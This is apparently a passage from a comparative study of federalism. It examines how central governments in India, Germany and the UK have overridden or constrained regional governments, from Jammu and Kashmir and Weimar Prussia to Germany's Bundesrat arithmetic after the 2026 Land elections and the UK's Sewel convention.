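According to *The Federalist Compromise* (Tillin, 2017), before 2014 the centre created new states with the consent of the states it divided. In 2014 a Congress-led government split Telangana from Andhra Pradesh against Andhra Pradesh's wishes. The centre went much further in Jammu and Kashmir in 2019. It revoked the state's constitutional autonomy, separated Ladakh from it and turned both parts into union territories, which the centre controls far more closely than it controls states.

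President's Rule made it easier for the centre to abolish the state of Jammu and Kashmir. Article 3 of the constitution requires the centre to consult a state's assembly first, but Jammu and Kashmir had no assembly at the time, so Parliament gave the state's views itself. The centre had also cut communications and detained three former chief ministers.

The government argued that the special status had always been temporary, had encouraged separatism and had discouraged investment. Opponents replied that nobody who represented the state had agreed to end it. In a chapter of *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding* (2025), by Fiseha, McCulloch and colleagues, Rekha Oleschak-Pillai calls the episode a "wake-up call" for states that the BJP does not run.

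The Supreme Court ruled more than four years later, on 11 December 2023, and all five judges upheld the end of autonomy. They also accepted the separation of Ladakh, but did not decide whether Parliament can turn an entire state into a union territory, because the government's lawyer had promised to restore Jammu and Kashmir's statehood. They ordered an election by September 2024, which an opposition party won. Kashmir Life's *LG Sinha Gives Assent to Six Bills* reports that the Lieutenant Governor, whom the centre appoints, approved six bills from the assembly's autumn session. Statehood had still not been restored at that point.

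Delhi, also a union territory, shows that the centre can undo such a government's victory in court. On 11 May 2023 the Supreme Court gave Delhi's elected ministers control over most of the city's civil servants. The centre took that control back by emergency decree eight days later, and Parliament then made the change permanent. The centre could not take this power from a full state in the same way.

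### Whether India's diversity still restrains the centre

Tillin is more hopeful about Indian federalism than most critics of Modi. She draws partly on the political scientist Paul Brass, who wrote in 1984 that national power in India was "extremely difficult to build and maintain" because the country is so large, diverse and fragmented. Indira Gandhi, then prime minister, tried to bypass local power by appealing to voters on dramatic national issues. Tillin sees Modi doing much the same, but points out that local factors still decided state elections in 2017. The states also became economically stronger after the 1991 reforms, when investors began to deal with chief ministers rather than seek licences in Delhi.

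Later events partly support her. The BJP lost its parliamentary majority in 2024, and the same fragmentation makes it hard to find a two-thirds majority for the 130th Amendment. In 2021 the government repealed three farm laws that critics saw as an intrusion into state powers, although mass protests by farmers did more to force the repeal than any state government did.

Oleschak-Pillai sees the same federation as being in its weakest period, despite the lawsuits and protests by state governments. The two views can be reconciled, because diversity makes it hard for one party to control every state for long but does not stop the centre from pressing one state at a time. Brass's argument therefore gives more reason to expect central dominance to end eventually than to expect any particular state government to survive it.

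### Which tools a court can stop quickly

| Tool | Case | Time from the start to the main court decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying bills | Tamil Nadu | About 3½ years | Ten bills approved, but another court suspended the laws a month later |
| Arrest | Jharkhand | 5 months | Bail, and a return to office |
| Withholding grants | West Bengal | 3 years, 7 months | The programme had to resume |
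| Defections | Maharashtra | 11 months | The Governor had acted wrongly, but the old government did not return |
| Abolishing a state | Jammu and Kashmir | 4 years, 4 months | Autonomy ended, and the question of statehood left open |

Judges could quickly stop two of these forms of pressure if they chose to, by freeing a jailed chief minister or by ordering a Governor to decide on a bill, which the court can do without examining the bill itself. In practice, bail took months because the money-laundering law makes it hard to grant, and the Supreme Court's 2025 opinion lets a court act against a Governor only after a long delay.

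Courts find it harder to deal with withheld money, because they usually have to examine disputed accounts before they can decide whether the centre had a good reason to withhold it. They can eventually order payment, but by then workers may have gone years without wages. Courts can do little to stop defections. They can regulate the vote that follows and perhaps unseat the rebels, but they cannot restore a chief minister's lost majority. If a law abolishes a state, a court could in principle suspend it the day it passes. The Supreme Court did not do so when Jammu and Kashmir lost its statehood in 2019, and by the time it ruled, the new administration had been running the territory for four years.

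The 130th Amendment would make arrests another form of pressure that courts cannot easily stop. A chief minister would have 30 days to get bail before losing office, and Soren and Kejriwal both took much longer.

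## Germany: the Bundesrat and the limits on federal coercion

Germany's federal government needs the Bundesrat's consent before it can force a Land to obey federal law, whereas India's central government can suspend a state government first and defend the decision afterwards. No German federal government has ever used this power of coercion. The drafters of the Basic Law had seen a weaker rule allow national governments to take control of every Land and then end Land self-government between July 1932 and February 1934.

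### How the Länder lost their self-government

In 1932, Prussia had about three-fifths of Germany's population and the country's largest police force. Otto Braun, a Social Democrat, had led its government for most of the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded after the First World War. His coalition lost its majority in April 1932. The Nazis and Communists held more than half the seats between them but would not govern together, so Braun's ministers stayed on as caretakers.

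The national chancellor, Franz von Papen, removed them on 20 July, using a decree that President Paul von Hindenburg had signed under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution. The article allowed the president to force a Land to meet its duties and to take emergency measures when public order was in serious danger. Papen cited street fighting three days earlier in Altona, a Prussian town next to Hamburg, in which 18 people had died. The national parliament could have demanded the decree's repeal, but Hindenburg had dissolved it in June. The Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the Länder, had no vote on the matter.

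Braun's ministers did not order the Prussian police to resist because the army was on Papen's side, mass unemployment made a general strike unlikely to succeed, and they hoped to win in court. Bavaria and Baden joined the lawsuit to protect themselves. On 25 October the judges found that Prussia had not breached its duties, but that the danger to public order justified a temporary takeover. Braun's ministers could still represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, but Papen's appointees kept the ministries and the police.

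Hermann Göring, as national commissioner for Prussia's interior ministry, therefore took over the Prussian police as soon as Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. The new government then removed what was left of Land self-government in just over a year.

| Date | Measure | What the Länder lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July 1932 | Decree under Article 48 | Prussia's ministers lost their ministries and police. |
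| 28 February 1933 | Reichstag Fire Decree | The national government could take over any Land that it said had failed to keep order. It sent commissioners to most of the Länder that the Nazis did not yet run. |
| 24 March 1933 | Enabling Act | The national cabinet could make laws without the Reichstag, the elected chamber, or the Reichsrat. |
| 31 March 1933 | First "coordination" law | Land parliaments lost their own election results. The government reallocated their seats according to the national vote of 5 March, leaving out the Communists. |
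| 7 April 1933 | Second "coordination" law | Governors chosen by Hitler could appoint and dismiss Land governments. |
| 30 January 1934 | Law on the Reconstruction of the Reich | The Land parliaments ceased to exist, and Land governments became subordinate to the national one. |
| 14 February 1934 | Law abolishing the Reichsrat | The Länder lost their place in national lawmaking. |

The Reichsrat approved the Enabling Act unanimously. By then Nazis or national commissioners controlled the Land governments that cast its votes, so the Reichsrat could no longer protect the Länder from the national government.

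### What the Basic Law changed

The Weimar constitution required a two-thirds majority for constitutional amendments, but it also let a law passed by such a majority depart from the constitution without changing its text. The Enabling Act worked this way. Article 79 of the Basic Law requires every amendment to change the text explicitly. An amendment also needs the votes of two-thirds of all Bundestag members, rather than two-thirds of those present, as under the Weimar constitution.

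The Enabling Act would have passed even if it had needed the votes of two-thirds of all Reichstag members. It won 444 votes out of 647, or 69%, after the government had arrested or driven out the Communist members and stationed stormtroopers at the vote. This is the best argument for Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, which protects the federal order, human dignity and democracy from amendment by any majority.

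The guarantee does not protect any particular Land or power. An amendment could move a subject such as policing or schools from the Länder to the federation, as long as the Länder kept enough powers to remain states in a real sense. The Federal Constitutional Court would have to decide where that limit lay.

The guarantee therefore depends on who sits on the court. The Bundestag and the Bundesrat each elect half of its 16 judges, by two-thirds majorities, so a governing party normally cannot fill the court alone. In December 2024 the two chambers wrote the number of judges and their twelve-year terms into the Basic Law, partly because governments in Poland and Hungary had taken over constitutional courts. They left the two-thirds rule for electing judges in an ordinary statute, so a Bundestag majority could change it over the Bundesrat's objection unless two-thirds of the Bundesrat supported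 that objection.

### Federal coercion under Article 37

Article 37 provides for federal coercion (*Bundeszwang*). If a Land fails to carry out its duties under the Basic Law or another federal law, the federal government may take the "necessary" measures to make it comply, but only with the Bundesrat's consent. To carry out these measures, it can give orders to every Land and its authorities.

| | Weimar Article 48 | India's Article 356 | Germany's Article 37 |
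|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Breach of a Land's duties, or serious danger to public order | Breakdown of constitutional government in a state | Breach of a Land's duties under federal law |
| Who must agree | The president. Parliament could demand repeal afterwards. | Both houses of Parliament, within two months afterwards | The Bundesrat, beforehand |
| Can the centre replace the regional government? | Papen did | Yes | Disputed. Most lawyers would allow a commissioner to take over particular tasks for a time. |

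Requiring consent beforehand is probably the most important difference. Under such a rule, Papen would have had to persuade a majority of the Länder in July 1932, when two of the larger ones were about to sue him. The Janata government in India could not have dismissed nine state governments in a day if the other states had needed to vote first.

Article 37 has never been applied (Meiertöns 2026, *Bundeszwang im Verfassungsschutzverbund*), so it is uncertain how far a federal government could go. Lawyers generally agree that the government could carry out a neglected task itself and bill the Land, but most doubt that it could dissolve a Land parliament or permanently dismiss a Land government. The Land could challenge any measure in the Federal Constitutional Court.

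Federal governments have usually taken such disputes to the Federal Constitutional Court. In 1958 several cities in Hesse planned referendums on nuclear weapons for the West German army, a federal matter, and the Land government refused to stop them. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government sued, and the court ruled that Hesse had breached its duty of loyalty to the federation. Hesse complied, so the federal government did not need to use coercion.

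The Länder have used the same court against a chancellor. In July 1960 Adenauer founded a national television company under his government's control, after years of complaining about the broadcasters that the Länder had set up. Four Länder run by the opposition sued. In December the court forbade the new channel to start broadcasting on 1 January, and in February 1961 it ruled that the federation had no power to run one. Leaders who want to weaken a democracy try to get control of television as one of their first steps. The Länder's lawsuit stopped Adenauer's channel before its first programme went out, whereas Indian states have often waited years for a ruling on something the centre had already done.

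Article 91 gives the federal government another override power besides Article 37. In an emergency that threatens the democratic order, the government can take command of a Land's police without the Bundesrat's prior consent, although the Bundesrat can end this at any time. A federal government that wanted to act quickly against a Land would find this route more attractive, and a hostile majority in the Bundesrat would have to meet and vote before it could respond.

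### Counting to 35 and 46

The Länder have 69 votes in the Bundesrat. The largest have far fewer than their populations would give them.

| Votes each | Länder | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria, Lower Saxony, North Rhine-Westphalia | 24 |
| 5 | Hesse | 5 |
| 4 | Berlin, Brandenburg, Rhineland-Palatinate, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt, Schleswig-Holstein, Thuringia | 28 |
| 3 | Bremen, Hamburg, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, Saarland | 12 |

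Of the Bundesrat's 69 votes, an ordinary decision needs 35 and a constitutional amendment needs 46, so Länder with 24 votes between them can block an amendment. The four most populous Länder have exactly 24 votes, and so do the seven least populous, which are home to only about a seventh of Germany's people. Amending the Basic Law therefore requires the support of at least ten of the sixteen Länder, even if the largest all agree.

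The thresholds are shares of all 69 votes, not just those cast, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Coalitions govern most Länder, and each Land must cast its votes as a block. Coalition agreements usually require the Land to abstain if the partners disagree. A small party that belongs to the national opposition can therefore deny the federal government a Land's votes even if the Land's premier supports the government.

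The Federal Constitutional Court enforced the block rule strictly in a 2002 dispute over Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's immigration law. The law needed Brandenburg's four votes to reach a 35-vote majority in the Bundesrat. Brandenburg's Social Democratic (SPD) premier voted yes, but his Christian Democratic (CDU) interior minister voted no. The Bundesrat's president counted this as a yes. Nine months later the court struck down the whole law because Brandenburg had not cast a valid vote.

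An abstention helps the federal government when a bill does not need consent, because the Bundesrat can only object to such a bill and an objection needs 35 votes. In recent parliaments a little under two-fifths of federal laws have been consent laws, which need the Bundesrat's approval to pass. Consent laws made up more than half until 2006, when the Länder gave up some of their vetoes in return for more legislative powers of their own.

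Whether a law needs the Bundesrat's consent depends mostly on how it affects the Länder's money and administration, not on how dangerous it might be to democracy. A change to the taxes that the Länder share needs consent, but a change to the rules for electing the Bundestag does not. In March 2023 the Social Democrats and their partners under Chancellor Olaf Scholz passed an electoral law that could have deprived two opposition parties of all their seats, and the Bundesrat fell short of the 35 votes needed to send it to mediation. The Länder's right to sue was more useful in this case than their votes. Bavaria's government and opposition members of the Bundestag challenged the law, and in July 2024 the Federal Constitutional Court restored the exemption that had protected the two parties.

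### The debt amendment of March 2025

In March 2025 Friedrich Merz, the CDU leader who was about to become chancellor, sought to amend the constitution to relax its limit on public borrowing. The amendment exempted most defence spending from the limit and created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure. His party, the SPD and the Greens together had the two-thirds majority needed to pass it in the outgoing Bundestag. In the newly elected Bundestag, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the Left would hold more than a third of the seats, enough to block it. The old Bundestag therefore voted on 18 March, a week before the new one met, and passed the amendment by 512 votes to 206.

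The Bundesrat approved the amendment three days later with 53 votes, seven more than it needed. Brandenburg, Rhineland-Palatinate, Saxony-Anhalt and Thuringia, which have four votes each, abstained. Each had a coalition partner whose national party opposed the amendment, either the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) or BSW, a party that had split from the Left. The amendment would have failed with eight fewer votes. Bavaria and any one other Land that voted for it could have defeated it by abstaining, and the junior party in Bavaria's coalition had resisted the amendment until a few days before the vote.

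Money probably helped the amendment pass, since it set aside €100 billion of the fund for the Länder and their municipalities and let the Länder borrow again. Even Bremen and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, where the Left shared power, voted in favour. The amendment did not threaten democracy, so the vote is weak evidence of how the Länder would treat one that did. But it shows that a central executive can get 46 votes within days if it has something to offer, and that a newly elected Bundestag offers little protection if the old one can still act.

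### Alignment and obstruction

Party alignment can weaken the Bundesrat as a check without any change to the law. For most of the 1980s, the parties that governed nationally under Helmut Kohl also had a majority there. A national leader with the support of Länder holding 35 votes could pass consent laws and use federal coercion under Article 37 against Länder governed by the opposition. Seven Länder can supply those votes if they include the largest. Once the leader's party starts winning regional elections, Article 37 is therefore a much weaker protection than the rules on constitutional amendments.

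Building a majority of 35 votes is slow, though, because Land elections fall on different dates over a five-year cycle and voters often use them to punish the parties in power nationally. Schröder took office in October 1998 with a friendly majority in the Bundesrat and lost it when his party was defeated in Hesse the following February. Proportional voting makes a majority even harder to reach, because the party that comes first in a Land usually needs a coalition partner, which can insist that the Land abstain. The Bundesrat's independence therefore depends partly on Germany's electoral system, not on federalism alone.

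Critics of the Bundesrat more often worry that it blocks too much. In 1997 SPD-led Länder stopped Kohl's tax reform after the SPD's national leader, Oskar Lafontaine, organised opposition to it. Defenders could say that the reform would have cost the Länder revenue, but few people doubted that the coming national election mattered too. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called the wider problem a "joint-decision trap". When both levels of government must agree, policies that no longer work can survive because some government always gains from keeping them.

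A Bundesrat veto that stops a would-be autocrat will also stop ordinary chancellors, who are far more common. It may even help an autocrat if voters tire of deadlock and turn to someone who promises to end it. But federal governments have usually managed to win enough votes. In July 2000 Schröder got his own tax reform through by promising federal money to Berlin, Brandenburg and Bremen, all of which had the CDU in government. Such deals help governments pass laws, but they may make the Bundesrat a weaker check on power, since a leader with worse aims could also buy votes one Land at a time.

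### The September 2026 elections

Three Länder that together hold 11 of the Bundesrat's votes held elections in September 2026. In Saxony-Anhalt, the AfD won 43.8% of the vote and 39 of the 83 seats, three short of a majority, according to Xinhua's *Merz says AfD cannot win absolute majority support in Germany* (2026). The other major parties ruled out a coalition with the AfD.

They failed to keep it out of office. The BSW announced in late November that its members would abstain in the vote for premier (*Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt*, 2026). On 8 December the AfD's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, fell one vote short in the first round and then won with 44 votes, two more than he needed. At least five members of other parties must have voted for him, but the ballot was secret, so nobody can show who they were. Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026)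 describes him as the first politician from a far-right party to lead a Land since the Second World War. The Land's domestic intelligence agency classes the AfD's branch there as a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation.

The AfD also came first in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern on 20 September, again without a majority, and the CDU dropped out of a Land parliament for the first time, according to n-tv's *AfD in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern vor der SPD* (2026). The other parties were able to form a government there. The SPD premier, Manuela Schwesig, won re-election on 16 November with 39 of 68 votes, matching the number of seats held by her new coalition with the Left and the Greens, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Schwesig erneut zur Ministerpräsidentin gewählt* (2026) reported. In Berlin, also on 20 September, the governing coalition of CDU and SPD lost its majority and the Left came first, according to n-tv's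 *Linke Spitzenkandidatin Eralp gewinnt Berliner Wahl deutlich vor der CDU* (2026). HEIST's *Die Linke Wins Berlin Election With 25.7% of the Vote* (2026) predicted that the Left would lead the next coalition.

| Land | Votes | Government before the election | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxony-Anhalt | 4 | CDU, SPD and FDP | AfD-led government without a majority |
| Mecklenburg-Vorpommern | 3 | SPD and Left | SPD, Left and Greens |
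| Berlin | 4 | CDU and SPD | CDU and SPD lost their majority; the Left came first |

Saxony-Anhalt's government decides how to cast the Land's four votes, so the AfD controls all four, about 6% of the Bundesrat, although it has fewer than half the seats in the Land's parliament. Even if the party led all five eastern Länder outside Berlin, it would have 19 votes, five too few to block a constitutional amendment alone. Andreas Bovenschulte, then the Bundesrat's president, had said in August that the chamber was well prepared for an AfD premier (Steinkohl 2026, *Bundesrat sieht sich gewappnet für mögliche AfD-Regierung*).

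The AfD's votes matter more in combination with abstentions. If it opposes an amendment, supporters need 46 of the remaining 65 votes. Saxony-Anhalt's change of government would have made no difference in March 2025, because the Land abstained anyway. But if Berlin and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern had also abstained, the debt amendment would have had exactly 46 votes. Losing Berlin may be the more immediate problem for Merz, whose federal coalition consists of the CDU, its Bavarian sister party (the CSU) and the SPD. Berlin's government had contained only parties from that coalition, so no partner from the national opposition could insist on an abstention. A coalition led by the Left could withhold Berlin's four votes whenever it disagreed with him.

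### When the Land is the danger

In Saxony-Anhalt, the federal government may need to restrain a regional one, the reverse of the usual worry about central power. Washington eventually had to act against the southern US states in much the same way. Merz said after the election that the Basic Law would still apply in Saxony-Anhalt under an AfD premier and that his government would enforce it. He did not mention coercion by name, as hpd's *Bundeszwang gegen ein AfD-regiertes Bundesland?* notes, but many people took his statement as a reference to Article 37. Schmitz (2026), in *Merz droht mit Bundeszwang*, calls Article 37 a blunt but important instrument.

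Federal coercion is blunt partly because it covers only breaches of federal duties. An elected AfD government may lawfully change school curricula or cut grants to groups it dislikes, provided it respects basic rights and can get any law or budget it needs through a parliament where it lacks a majority. Meiertöns considers a harder case, the Land's domestic intelligence office, which answers to the Land's interior minister. Abusing or reshaping that office could break federal law and give the federal government grounds to intervene. A government could also do a good deal of damage through appointments and neglect before anyone could prove a breach.

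Using Article 37 too readily would be dangerous as well. Papen justified his takeover of Prussia as a defence of public order, and six months later Hitler's government inherited control of the state. If Merz's government sent a commissioner to Saxony-Anhalt over a minor or doubtful breach, a later AfD chancellor could cite the precedent against Länder that resisted. The need for Bundesrat consent makes misuse less likely under either chancellor, unless the chancellor's allies control 35 votes.

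Saxony-Anhalt could not block coercion by itself. It has four of the Bundesrat's 69 votes, and the federal government would need 35 of the other 65. The CDU/CSU, SPD, Greens and Left were united in the debate after the election, according to *Nach AfD-Sieg in Sachsen-Anhalt*. But they have not yet had to agree on whether a particular act by Siegmund's government is serious enough to justify the first use of Article 37.

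## The UK: devolved governments under a sovereign Parliament

A UK government with a majority in the House of Commons can take back regional powers more easily than the central government in India or Germany can, and it could abolish the Scottish Parliament with an ordinary Act. The House of Lords, Westminster's unelected upper chamber, can normally delay a bill for about a year but cannot stop it, and no devolved government has a vote there.

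The devolved governments therefore depend on UK ministers' reluctance to use powers they clearly have. Since 2018 that reluctance has kept all three governments in existence, but Westminster has still repeatedly made laws on devolved matters against their wishes.

### Westminster's power and the Sewel convention

The Scotland Act 1998 gave the Scottish Parliament power to legislate on devolved matters without removing Westminster's. For years lawyers treated the clause that preserves Westminster's power as a formality. McKay explains in *How devolution works*, a briefing for the Scottish Parliament, that the Supreme Court has since read the clause more broadly. The Scottish Parliament can amend or repeal UK laws on devolved matters, but it cannot make their effect depend on the agreement of Scottish ministers or courts.

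A dispute in 2018 showed how much this shared power favours Westminster. That March the Scottish Parliament passed a bill on what would happen to EU law in devolved areas after Brexit. The UK's law officers referred it to the Supreme Court, so it could not become law until the judges had ruled. Meanwhile Westminster passed its own withdrawal Act without the Scottish Parliament's consent, and added that Act to the list of statutes that Scottish legislation may not modify. In December the judges ruled that almost all of the bill had been within the Scottish Parliament's powers when it was passed, but that the new Act had since put many of its provisions outside them. Scottish ministers dropped the bill. In Germany, changing a Land's constitutional powers during a lawsuit would require two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

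The main protection against this is the Sewel convention. In 1998 Lord Sewel, a government minister, told the House of Lords he expected that Westminster would not normally legislate on devolved matters without the devolved legislature's consent. A convention is a rule of political practice without legal force. Sceptical Scot's *Conventional wisdom* (2017) explains that a statute removing Westminster's power to legislate would have made little sense in a system where Parliament can make or unmake any law.

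When a UK bill touches devolved matters, the Scottish Government normally has two weeks to send the Scottish Parliament a memorandum on it. A committee usually examines the memorandum, and members can then vote to give or refuse consent. This process applies only to bills, not to regulations that UK ministers make under existing Acts, although McKay notes that Westminster has given ministers more and more powers to make such regulations in devolved areas since 2016. UK ministers also decide whether a bill touches devolved matters, and Allen and Paun write in *Labour should commit to both the letter and the spirit* that the devolved governments have no way to dispute that decision.

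Westminster wrote the convention into the Scotland Act in 2016. The Supreme Court considered whether courts could enforce it in the *Miller* case, decided in January 2017, which was mainly about whether ministers could begin Brexit without an Act of Parliament. The Scottish and Welsh governments joined the case, and the Scottish Government argued that the convention would apply to such an Act. All eleven judges held that enforcing the convention was not a matter for the courts. They reasoned that the statute only "recognised" what Parliament would "normally" do, which recorded a political practice without turning it into a legal rule. No court will therefore stop a bill because a devolved legislature has refused consent, or decide whether the circumstances are normal.

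A few senior judges suggested in a 2005 case that courts might refuse to apply a statute that attacked the rule of law, for example by abolishing judicial review. No UK court has ever refused on that ground, and courts would be unlikely to start with a law that merely took powers back from Scotland or Wales.

### Laws passed without consent

The convention worked well for about two decades. Allen and Paun count more than 200 Acts to which devolved legislatures consented between 1999 and 2019, and only nine refusals, most of which led to amendments that settled the dispute. But in the 2019–24 parliament, devolved legislatures refused consent in more than one vote in five, with 28 refusals on 19 bills and 99 votes of consent on 56, according to the Institute for Government's *The Sewel convention in practice*.

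The governments disagree about how many laws Westminster has passed without consent. *The Governance of the Union*, a 2024 report by a House of Lords committee, gives their differing lists. The table counts the Acts on these lists from 2018 to May 2024.

| Legislature that did not consent | UK Government's count | Devolved government's count |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish Parliament | 10 | 12 |
| Senedd (the Welsh parliament) | 12 | 19 |
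| Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 | No separate list |
| All three, counting each Act once | 20 | 27, with both sides' lists combined |

The UK Government's count of 20 includes three cases only because the Northern Ireland Assembly had just resumed work in 2024 and had no time to vote. Most of the difference between 20 and 27 comes from Acts that UK ministers said did not need consent.

UK ministers defended this record in evidence to the committee, arguing that "not normally does not mean never". They said they had legislated with consent hundreds of times and without it only as a last resort. Brexit explains much of the record, because a government that had promised to leave the EU could hardly let Edinburgh or Cardiff prevent it. But the committee found that Westminster had also overridden refusals on bills unrelated to Brexit.

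Threatening to refuse consent can still win changes to a bill. In 2020 the UK Government removed the Scottish provisions from an immigration bill to avoid a refusal, and in 2022 it amended a health bill until the Scottish and Welsh governments could support it. The threat works when UK ministers want agreement more than they want the disputed clause. A government trying to gather power would probably want the clauses that mattered most more than it wanted agreement.

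Relations improved after Labour took office in London in July 2024. According to McKay, the Scottish Parliament had not refused consent to any bill since then by May 2026, partly because the UK and Scottish governments negotiated for longer beforehand. Paun and Fright, in *The Burnham government needs a new strategy for the Union*, describe a few partial exceptions elsewhere. Westminster passed a policing bill without the Senedd's consent after opposition parties there outvoted the Welsh Government, which supported the bill. Westminster also passed a bill on which Northern Ireland's ministers could not agree a position. The UK Government has passed at least 22 bills without devolved consent since 2018, including these two.

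Labour had also promised a new memorandum to strengthen the convention, but Paun and Fright saw no progress on it two years later. The improvement therefore depends on the choices of particular ministers, and their successors could return to the earlier practice without changing any law.

### The Internal Market Act

The most important of these laws is the United Kingdom Internal Market Act 2020. UK ministers accepted that every section related to devolved matters. The Scottish Parliament and the Senedd refused consent and the Northern Ireland Assembly did not give it, but the bill became law 99 days after ministers introduced it.

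Under the Act, goods that a business can lawfully sell in one part of the UK can generally be sold in the others. If the Scottish Parliament bans a type of packaging that remains legal in England, Scottish manufacturers have to obey the ban, but a shop in Glasgow can go on selling English goods in that packaging. The Scottish law remains valid but does not apply to those goods. Since England is by far the largest market, a Scottish or Welsh rule may achieve little beyond putting local firms at a disadvantage.

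Ministers argued that businesses needed to trade across the UK without meeting four sets of rules, and that EU law had limited the devolved governments in a similar way before Brexit. This is a fair point, but EU law gave governments more scope to make rules that protected health or the environment. The Act has few such general exceptions, and only UK ministers can add to them. They must first ask the devolved governments for consent, but can go ahead without it after a month.

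In 2023 the Scottish Government needed an exception for a scheme to charge a refundable deposit on drinks containers. UK ministers offered one that excluded glass bottles, and the Scottish Government postponed the scheme within weeks. Many businesses had already objected to its cost and design, so it might have failed anyway. In 2025 the UK Government promised to approve any exception that all four governments agree on through their joint policy frameworks, but UK ministers still decide when the governments disagree.

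The Act also lets UK ministers spend money directly on matters such as infrastructure and culture in the devolved nations. Labour kept this power. In December 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told his cabinet in a memo to avoid an "overly deferential" approach to devolved governments, according to Nation.Cymru's *No apologies for devolved spending, says Starmer after leaked memo* (2026). That month a group of Labour members of the Senedd, several of them former ministers, protested that under a Conservative government they would have called for a judicial review, LabourList's *Labour MSs accuse Keir Starmer of ‘undermining devolution’* (2025) reported. Politicians do sometimes defend regional powers against their own party's national leader, though these members were also about to face an election that Labour expected to lose.

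### Blocking a Scottish bill

Section 35 of the Scotland Act lets a UK minister stop a Scottish bill from becoming law even if the Scottish Parliament had the power to pass it. The minister has four weeks to act and must give reasons. The minister must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the bill would breach international obligations, harm defence or national security, or change the law on a matter reserved to Westminster and make that law work less well.

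Alister Jack, the Scottish Secretary in a Conservative government, used the power in January 2023, the only time any minister had done so up to May 2026. The Scottish Parliament had passed a bill that would have let people change their legal sex without a medical diagnosis and from the age of 16 instead of 18. Jack said that this would interfere with equality law, which is reserved. The Scottish Government replied that he simply disliked the policy, and went to court. A Scottish judge upheld his order that December, and the Scottish Government did not appeal.

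Section 35 is narrower than an Indian Governor's power to reserve a bill for the President, which has no deadline and requires no reasons. But the judge asked only whether Jack had reasonable grounds, not whether he was right, so a minister who prepares the case carefully will be hard to defeat in court. The UK Government also had little reason to fear a backlash for blocking the bill, since polls found that most Scottish voters opposed its main changes.

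### Suspending one government and abolishing another

Northern Ireland had its own parliament, usually known as Stormont, from 1921. The Ulster Unionist Party governed continuously, and the Catholic minority faced discrimination in housing, jobs and local elections. For decades Westminster avoided legislating on Stormont's subjects without its consent. Evans traces the Sewel convention to this practice in *A tale as old as (devolved) time?*. McCorkindale, an adviser to a Scottish Parliament committee, writes that the presumption against interference was strong and that Westminster departed from it because of political violence.

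In March 1972, less than two months after soldiers shot dead 13 people at a civil rights march in Derry, Prime Minister Edward Heath demanded control of security in Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland's ministers refused and said they would resign. Heath announced on 24 March that he would suspend their parliament at Stormont, and the UK Parliament had passed the necessary Act by 30 March. The Act gave the Northern Ireland government's powers to a minister in London and let UK ministers make most of the region's laws by order. The arrangement was meant to last a year but, apart from five months in 1974, it continued until December 1999.

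A convention that had lasted half a century ended in under a week once Heath and Parliament agreed that it should. Heath was not trying to escape a check on his own power, and Stormont had given London strong reasons to intervene much earlier. UK ministers no longer have a standing power to suspend Northern Ireland's institutions. When its power-sharing government collapsed in 2017 and again in 2022, civil servants ran the departments and Westminster passed the budgets. A return to direct rule would need a new Act, which could pass as quickly as the first.

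The abolition of the Greater London Council, the city's government, looks more like a national leader removing an opponent. Labour won control of the council in 1981, and the council's leader, Ken Livingstone, became one of Margaret Thatcher's best-known critics. The council displayed London's unemployment figures on the roof of its headquarters, across the river from Parliament. In 1983, Thatcher's Conservatives promised to abolish it and six other large urban councils, all run by Labour. They called these councils a wasteful extra layer of government, and there was a serious case that the boroughs could do much of their work.

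The government's first bill would have cancelled the Greater London Council elections due in 1985 and filled the council with borough nominees, giving the Conservatives control before abolition. The House of Lords rejected this, so the existing councillors stayed on for an extra year. But the Lords did not stop the council from being abolished at the end of March 1986, and London had no elected city-wide government for the next 14 years. Most Londoners had opposed abolition in polls, yet the Conservatives gained two seats in the city at the next general election.

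### How far political cost restrains London

Scotland and Wales have better political protection than the GLC had, because their voters chose devolution in referendums. In 1997, 74% voted for a Scottish Parliament. Welsh voters approved an assembly that year by a very narrow margin, but in 2011 almost two-thirds backed full lawmaking powers. In Northern Ireland, 71% endorsed the 1998 peace agreement that set up the present institutions. The agreement is also tied to a treaty with Ireland, so ending those institutions permanently would cause an international dispute and might restart the violence.

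The risk of secession has both protected Scotland's existing powers and brought it new ones. Two days before the 2014 independence referendum, with polls close, the leaders of the three main UK parties promised the Scottish Parliament extensive new powers if voters stayed in the union. Scotland voted to stay by 55% to 45%, and the Scotland Act 2016 carried out most of the promise. The Act also states that Scotland's institutions are permanent unless its people decide otherwise in a referendum. Wales got a similar statement a year later.

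The statement's declared purpose is to "signify the commitment" of the UK Parliament and Government. It is valuable because a government that closed the Scottish Parliament without a referendum would break a public promise that every voter could understand. In Weingast's terms, such a breach would give opponents a clear signal on which to coordinate. The Internal Market Act made many devolved laws less effective but gave opponents no such signal, because it closed no institution and took no subject off the devolved list.

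The timing of that Act also suggests that fear of secession is a weaker check on London than its defenders hope. Most polls in the second half of 2020 showed a majority for Scottish independence, the longest such run on record at the time, and the government passed the bill that December anyway. It could take that risk because Scotland cannot hold a lawful referendum without Westminster's agreement. The threat of secession most restrains a prime minister who badly wants to keep the union together. A leader who mainly wanted power might not mind losing Scotland, particularly if few of its voters supported the leader's party.

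### After the elections of May 2026

After the elections to the Scottish Parliament and the Senedd in May 2026, Labour governed the UK but was out of office in all three devolved capitals. Northern Ireland held no election that year. In Wales, where Labour had led every government since devolution began, Plaid Cymru defeated it heavily, as The Irish Times' *Plaid do like to be beside the seaside* (2026) reported.

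| | Head of government | Party | Next or latest election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | John Swinney | Scottish National Party (SNP) | May 2026 |
| Wales | Rhun ap Iorwerth | Plaid Cymru | May 2026 |
| Northern Ireland | Michelle O'Neill and Emma Little-Pengelly, jointly | Sinn Féin and the Democratic Unionist Party | Due in 2027 |

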